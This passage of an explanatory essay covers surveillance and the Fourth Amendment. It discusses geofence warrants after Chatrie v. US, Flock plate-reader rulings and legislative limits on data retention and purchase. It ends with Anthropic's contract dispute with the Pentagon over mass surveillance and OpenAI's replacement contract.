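| Fine one violation in 100, chosen at random | Yes | No |
| Let officers decide which violations to pursue | Yes | Yes |

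The legal scholars Bernard Harcourt and Tracey Meares argued in 2011 for using random selection in police searches. Choosing whom to fine by lottery would also solve the problem of fines set for a 1% chance of detection, because the chance of paying would stay at 1%.

People who mainly fear full enforcement should want tolerances, human review and fewer cameras, while those who mainly fear selective enforcement have reason to distrust human review and may prefer automated systems that also penalize officials. Bambauer takes both dangers seriously. She argues that under today's criminal laws, perfect detection would either turn much of the population into convicts or let the government show leniency to whomever it liked. Selective leniency is more likely where detection costs little but arrests and trials remain expensive.

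Even full enforcement would not prevent a legislature from singling people out through the wording of a law. A city could ban sleeping in parks and punish every violation, and nearly everyone it punished would be homeless.

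## Whether law and refusal can replace the protection that cost gave

When a search has become easy, a court can make it hard again by requiring the police to persuade a judge first. Kerr (2011) argued in *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment* that the Supreme Court has done this for generations, mostly by intuition.

Kerr starts from an imaginary Year Zero in which neither criminals nor police have any tools. Officers can watch people in public, question witnesses, search houses and make arrests, and the rules strike some balance between their power and everyone's privacy. New tools upset that balance. The Court tends to tighten the rules when a tool makes evidence much easier to get, and to loosen them when a tool makes it much harder. A car, for example, lets a suspect drive the evidence away while an officer seeks a warrant, so police with probable cause can search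 a car without one. A thermal imager lets officers detect heat through the wall of a house, so they need a warrant to use one.

Slobogin (2011), in *An Original Take on Originalism*, replied that equilibrium-adjustment does not easily explain many of the Court's decisions and gives little help with the hardest questions. One difficulty is choosing which balance to restore. American cities had no professional police in 1791, when the states ratified the Fourth Amendment, so restoring that balance would give much stricter rules than restoring the balance of 1985. Kerr has since become more confident in the theory, and in Stanford Law School's *A Path Forward for the Fourth Amendment* he calls it the Court's "adopted methodology".

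Kerr applies the theory to arrests as well as searches. But the Court has not tightened the rules on arrests for minor offenses to make up for evidence becoming easier to gather, and *Atwater* and *Whren* still stand.

### From GPS trackers to phone records

In *Jones*, the 2012 case about a GPS tracker on a suspect's car, all nine justices ruled against the government, but for different reasons. Five did so because officers had attached the tracker to private property. That reasoning does little to limit the use of phone records or roadside cameras, because police don't have to touch anything. An overlapping group of five thought that long-term tracking invaded a reasonable expectation of privacy even on public roads, partly because police could seldom have afforded it before.

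A majority of the Supreme Court accepted the second argument in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating a string of Radio Shack robberies obtained records of the cell towers that Timothy Carpenter's phone had connected to. One phone company supplied 127 days of records, with an average of 101 locations a day. The Court held, by five votes to four, that obtaining seven days or more of these records is a search, for which police generally need a warrant.

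The Court stressed that phone companies keep location records on everyone, so police can choose a suspect later and then look back. These records do more than make surveillance cheaper. Police could once have paid enough agents to follow Carpenter for a week, but no amount of money would have let them follow him through a week that had already passed.

In *Carpenter*, the Court did not decide whether police could obtain less than a week of records without a warrant. It also did not address requests for the records of every phone in an area, or surveillance for foreign affairs and national security.

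### *Chatrie* and the robbed credit union

The Supreme Court settled the question about short periods in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). In May 2019, an armed man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Security footage showed him apparently talking on a phone, but police could not identify him. They obtained a *geofence warrant*, which orders a company to search its records for phones that were in a given area at a given time.

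The warrant went to Google, whose Location History service had more than 500 million users. It recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 meters, and could estimate which floor of a building the phone was on. Google gave police the data in three steps:

| Step | What Google provided | Period covered | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Locations within 150 meters of the credit union, without names | 1 hour | 19 |
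| 2 | Locations anywhere, without names | 2 hours | 9 |
| 3 | Names, email addresses and phone numbers | – | 3 |

Okello Chatrie was one of the three. He had arrived about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential area immediately after it.

On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled by six votes to three that police had conducted a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five justices and relied mainly on *Carpenter*. Location History recorded about 720 positions a day, seven times as many as Carpenter's phone company had, and it was far more precise. The tower records could at best place Carpenter within an eighth of a square mile, an area more than 250 times the size of a circle with a 20-meter radius. Police could also pick any place, such as a protest march or a private home, and find out afterward who had been there.

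The government argued that two hours of data reveal little. Kagan answered that a single trip to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic can reveal a lot, and that police who pick two hours from a complete record still have the whole record to choose from. She also asked whether police who could freely take six hours of data could take another six after a half-hour break.

Justice Neil Gorsuch cast the sixth vote but would have ruled that the location data were Chatrie's own property. Justice Samuel Alito wrote the main dissent, and Justices Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett each joined parts of it. Alito argued that the search covered only two hours and centered on a public place, and that Chatrie had chosen to turn on a service most Google users don't use. He pointed out that police can still get bank records without a warrant, even though those can also show which clinics, churches and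 political groups a person pays.

Alito's comparison of location data with bank records is hard to answer. Kagan argued that bank records are less revealing and more willingly shared, but a year of card payments may reveal more about a person than two hours of movements.

He also complained that the ruling came too late to matter. In July 2025 Google had moved Location History from its own servers to users' phones, and Google says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. Police had sent Google 982 such warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. Kerr's 2011 article recommends that the Court wait for a technology to settle before making rules for it. Waiting lowers the risk of a bad rule, but in this case the Court ruled seven years after the warrant, when the main database was gone.

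### What the warrant has to contain

The Court returned the case to a federal appeals court to decide whether the geofence warrant was valid. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have found at least the second and third steps unlawful, because officers chose whom to investigate further without returning to a judge. The officers had first asked for more data and account details on all 19 people and narrowed the list only because Google insisted.

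The ruling probably won't help Chatrie himself, because courts usually admit evidence that police obtained by relying in good faith on a warrant, even if the warrant was defective. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) predicts that this exception will apply to him. An essay in Lawfare argues that calling something a search means only that it must be reasonable, which does not guarantee real limits on police.

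A warrant gives less protection the more people it covers. Suppose an application takes an officer two hours, at $50 an hour, and a judge needs 15 minutes to read it. Applying for a warrant on one suspect costs the police $100, which is no obstacle. Applying separately for each of 10 million people would occupy 12,500 officers and about 1,600 judges for a year. Requiring a separate warrant for each person therefore restores something like the old protection, because the cost rises with the number of people searched.

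AI could write the applications, which may save officers time. Judges would still have to read them, unless they handed that to a model too. Police would also need facts about each person, which they would not have for most of the 10 million.

A single geofence warrant can cover a whole crowd. If 20,000 people attend a march, the same $100 comes to half a cent per person. If courts approve such warrants easily, *Chatrie* will do little to protect protesters. A judge could instead require probable cause for every person in the area, but that would rule out nearly all geofence warrants, including those used to investigate robberies.

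### Records that companies hold

*Chatrie* greatly weakens the third-party doctrine for phones. Kagan wrote that people do not give up their privacy just by "doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". She compared Location History to emails, photographs and calendars, and the law firm Paul, Weiss advised companies that the government may now need a warrant for these too. Tokson described the doctrine as "if not entirely dead, on life support" in *Breaking Down Chatrie v. US, the Supreme Court’s Landmark Fourth Amendment Decision* (Dorf on Law, 2026). Kerr told Stanford Law School that the Constitution may now give people more privacy on their phones than in their homes.

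But the Court did not overrule its decisions on bank records and dialed telephone numbers. Alito asked whether police now need a warrant for someone's Amazon purchases, Google searches or Venmo payments, and the majority did not answer. State courts had already split over orders to identify everyone who searched for certain words. Colorado's supreme court required a warrant, according to Paul, Weiss, while Pennsylvania's did not.

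The government can also buy data instead of demanding it. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, argue that payment should make no difference, since a person whose flashlight app sells their location has shared it even less willingly than Chatrie did. But they don't expect the courts to settle this soon, because agencies buy in secret and few people learn that they have grounds to sue. Immigration and Customs Enforcement has argued that the Fourth Amendment does not apply to location data tied to an advertising number instead of a phone number, although analysts can often work out whose phone it is.

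*Chatrie* does not cover foreign-intelligence collection either. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the government collects the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, including their messages to and from Americans. FBI agents can search those communications for an American's name. In April 2024 a proposal to require a warrant for most of those searches failed in the House of Representatives on a 212–212 vote. Congress instead added other restrictions and renewed the program for two years.

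The Court also did not limit how the government analyzes records it obtained lawfully. An agency that already holds tax, benefit and travel records can have a model read them all without conducting a new search.

### Plate readers after *Chatrie*

Public cameras are the most contested case. Kagan distinguished a 1983 decision that let police follow a beeper without a warrant. One of her reasons was that the beeper tracked a car only on public roads. A license plate reader also records only what happens on the road.

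In January 2026, before *Chatrie*, a federal judge in Norfolk, Virginia, ruled against two drivers who had sued over the city's Flock cameras, finding that the city's use of them was not a search. According to Courthouse News, the cameras had photographed one driver 475 times and the other 325 times over four months, or about four and three times a day. Location History provides 720 positions a day. The difference will shrink as cities install more cameras.

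The first ruling after *Chatrie* also favored the police. As Kerr explains in Reason's *Use of Flock Cameras Is Not a Fourth Amendment "Search"* (2026), officers investigating two kidnappings in California got four photographs of the defendant's car from each of two cities. In September a federal judge found that these photographs could not show all his movements or reveal much about his private life.

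On October 1 a federal judge in Oklahoma, Sara Hill, ruled the other way (Smalley 2026, *Oklahoma judge’s Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court’s digital evidence decision*). A sheriff's deputy saw Melisa Kyle change lanes without signaling. Under *Whren* he could stop her for that, whatever his real reason. But he had noticed her California plate and searched Flock's national database, which showed 50 sightings of her car in several states over a month. He questioned her about her travels, searched the car and found methamphetamine. Hill excluded the drugs because the deputy needed a warrant to search the database and didn't have one.

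Kagan refused to let the answer depend on how much data police took from a database that holds far more. Both results may seem reasonable, since eight photographs reveal much less than a month of travel, but the California ruling is probably wrong if her reasoning applies to plate readers. Hill's ruling has less support if that reasoning applies only to phones.

Neither ruling binds other judges. A federal appeals court in Atlanta heard a similar case in July, and the Norfolk drivers have appealed. By November, recent federal and state decisions were moving against the cameras, according to *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* (Tokson, 2026). But Flock says Hill's ruling conflicts with most decisions on the subject.

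### Making a step expensive again

Legislatures do not have to wait for a lawsuit, and they can set numerical limits that judges find hard to justify setting themselves. The remedies make different steps harder in the process that leads from a record to a penalty.

| Remedy | Step it makes harder | Examples and status |
|---|---|---|
| Removing cameras | Recording | More than 80 cities have canceled plate reader contracts or declined to renew them |
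| Banning face recognition | Identifying | San Francisco banned its use by city agencies in 2019; Congress has not passed a federal moratorium first proposed in 2020 |
| Deleting records quickly | Interpreting old records | New Hampshire's limit for plate scans is three minutes and Virginia's is 21 days, with exceptions |
| Requiring warrants for database searches | Identifying and interpreting | The PEEPS Act, a model law, needs a legislature to adopt it |
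| Banning government purchases of data | Recording | The House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act in 2024, but the Senate did not; Montana passed a similar state law in 2025 |
| Withholding federal grants | Recording and identifying | The proposed federal moratorium on face recognition includes this |
| Allowing searches only after a reported serious crime | Identifying and interpreting | Tokson has proposed this |

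Bans on recording give the strongest protection against a future government, because it cannot search records that nobody made. They also deprive investigators of the most evidence. A ban that covers only one agency is easy to get around. *The Washington Post* reported in 2024 that San Francisco officers had asked neighboring police departments to run face recognition searches for them.

Limiting how long scans are kept preserves some of the cameras' benefit. At Flock's rate of 20 billion scans a month, a 21-day limit would leave about 14 billion scans stored, and a three-minute limit about 1.4 million. Under a three-minute limit, police can still catch a stolen car as it passes, but they can't look up where it was last week. If New Hampshire's three-minute rule had applied to all the cameras that recorded Kyle's car, the deputy would have found almost nothing.

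AI creates a loophole in deletion rules. Software could analyze each day's footage before the deletion deadline and save a list of the people who attended a march. The agency could then delete the video, as the law requires, and keep the list. A deletion law therefore has to cover conclusions drawn from the records as well as the records.

The PEEPS Act sets its limit at 24 hours. If a warrant were required only for records more than a day old, police could look for a kidnapper's car at once, while a search like the deputy's would need a judge's approval. But officers could search for the same critic every morning and keep the results, and after 30 days they would have the month of travel that the law was supposed to protect. Kagan's question about when a permitted period restarts applies here too, though a legislature could answer it by limiting repeated searches for the same person.

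A ban on government purchases from data brokers would close the gap that *Chatrie* left. Laperruque and Ringrose were still urging Congress to pass the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act in July 2026. The act's wording matters because a company could analyze the data itself and sell an agency only a list of names. Withholding grants is a weaker measure because it makes equipment more expensive for a small town but does little to stop a federal agency or a wealthy city.

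Tokson's proposal most directly addresses political abuse. If police can search only after someone reports a serious crime, they have to start with an offense and look for the person responsible, so they could not pick 1,000 critics and look for something to charge each of them with. The rule would allow a search after the Virginia robbery but not after Kyle's lane change.

The rule would make it harder to investigate crimes that nobody reports, such as bribery or a planned attack, and legislators would have to decide what counts as serious. It also relies on officials not to invent reports, though a false report leaves a record that a court can examine later.

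### Anthropic and the Department of War

While Congress debated limits on buying and searching data, the AI company Anthropic tried to set its own limits by contract. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and the company's model Claude was in use on classified networks. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that Pentagon AI contracts allow "any lawful use".

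Anthropic agreed to nearly all military and intelligence uses but refused two: mass surveillance of Americans, and weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. Amodei was concerned about surveillance because agencies can legally buy Americans' personal records and have a model combine them, so a contract permitting every lawful use would allow this.

The department replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it called illegal. It objected to letting a supplier decide which military uses were acceptable, and said it could not risk a company restricting a tool that troops depended on. Amodei answered that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

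The dispute was partly about what *mass surveillance* means. The department could truthfully say that the law forbids spying on Americans without authority, but Anthropic was worried about analysis that the law does not treat as spying.

The department threatened to cancel the contract, to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or to compel its cooperation under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law. Anthropic pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, since the department would be treating its product as both dangerous and essential. On February 27, about an hour before the department's deadline, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation later that day, after the deadline passed, and made it formal the following week. Congress created the power to make such designations mainly to keep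 out equipment that a foreign adversary might sabotage.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different statutes. On March 26 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked Trump's order and one of the designations. She found that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism, which she called "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". On April 8 a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case, and scheduled arguments for May. It said that a financial loss to one company mattered less than the military's control over its technology during a war. The two orders, neither of them final, left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but free to work with other agencies.

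### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of Trump's order. Its first published terms allowed all lawful purposes and listed existing laws that the department would follow. Critics objected that these terms would permit the analysis of purchased data, which Anthropic had refused to allow.

A few days later OpenAI published an amendment under which its system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The ban explicitly covers deliberate tracking using personal data the government has bought. Intelligence agencies within the department, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use the system. OpenAI said it would run the models on its own cloud, keep its safety filters and involve its own staff with security clearances.

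The amended contract goes further than *Chatrie* on purchased data, but it bans only intentional or deliberate surveillance. An agency that collects a foreigner's messages also collects Americans' messages to that person, and it can call this incidental. The amendment also ties the ban to existing law, so the government could argue that anything the law permits is not surveillance under the contract. OpenAI can end the contract if the department breaks it, but it would first have to learn of the breach, and most of the work is secret.

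### Would another model do?

Patel's estimate of the cost of watching every American camera appeared soon after the designation. He admired Anthropic's refusal but doubted that such refusals could work for long, because he expected open-weight models to match today's best models within a year or so. Anyone can download open-weight models and run them without the developer's permission, so the government would need at most one willing supplier. He wanted laws and social norms against mass surveillance instead.

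He may have been too cautious about the simplest tasks. His own estimate assumed a small, cheap model, and reading camera images does not require the best model. A refusal matters more for difficult work, such as planning an investigation across many databases, but it may delay that work by only months.

But a government that wants to watch everyone needs computers as well as a model. Few companies have enough chips to run Patel's full system, and they could refuse for longer than a model developer could. Their refusal would not help the 1,000 critics, because a government could analyze those critics' records on a few of its own machines.

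Google's change to Location History was harder to work around than Anthropic's contract terms. Once Google no longer held the data, the police could not get it from Google by warrant, payment or threat. But Google collected the data in the first place, and other apps still collect similar data.

Anthropic's critics also objected on principle. Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, asked whether elected leaders or corporate executives should control the military. Voters cannot remove Amodei, and another executive might refuse to support a policy that most voters want. The objection is strongest when a company has no competitors, or when it changes its terms after soldiers have come to rely on its product.

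Refusal is a weaker protection when a company states its limits before signing a contract and the government can buy from someone else. The department replaced Anthropic's offer with OpenAI's on the same day. The department could have respected both sides' choices by declining to buy from Anthropic, but the designation also threatened Anthropic's business with other military contractors.

Congress had not decided that the government should analyze purchased data about Americans in bulk, either. The House had voted in 2024 to ban many of those purchases. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill to bar the department from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans. Such a law would bind every supplier, including the government's own programmers, and voters could remove the people who wrote it.
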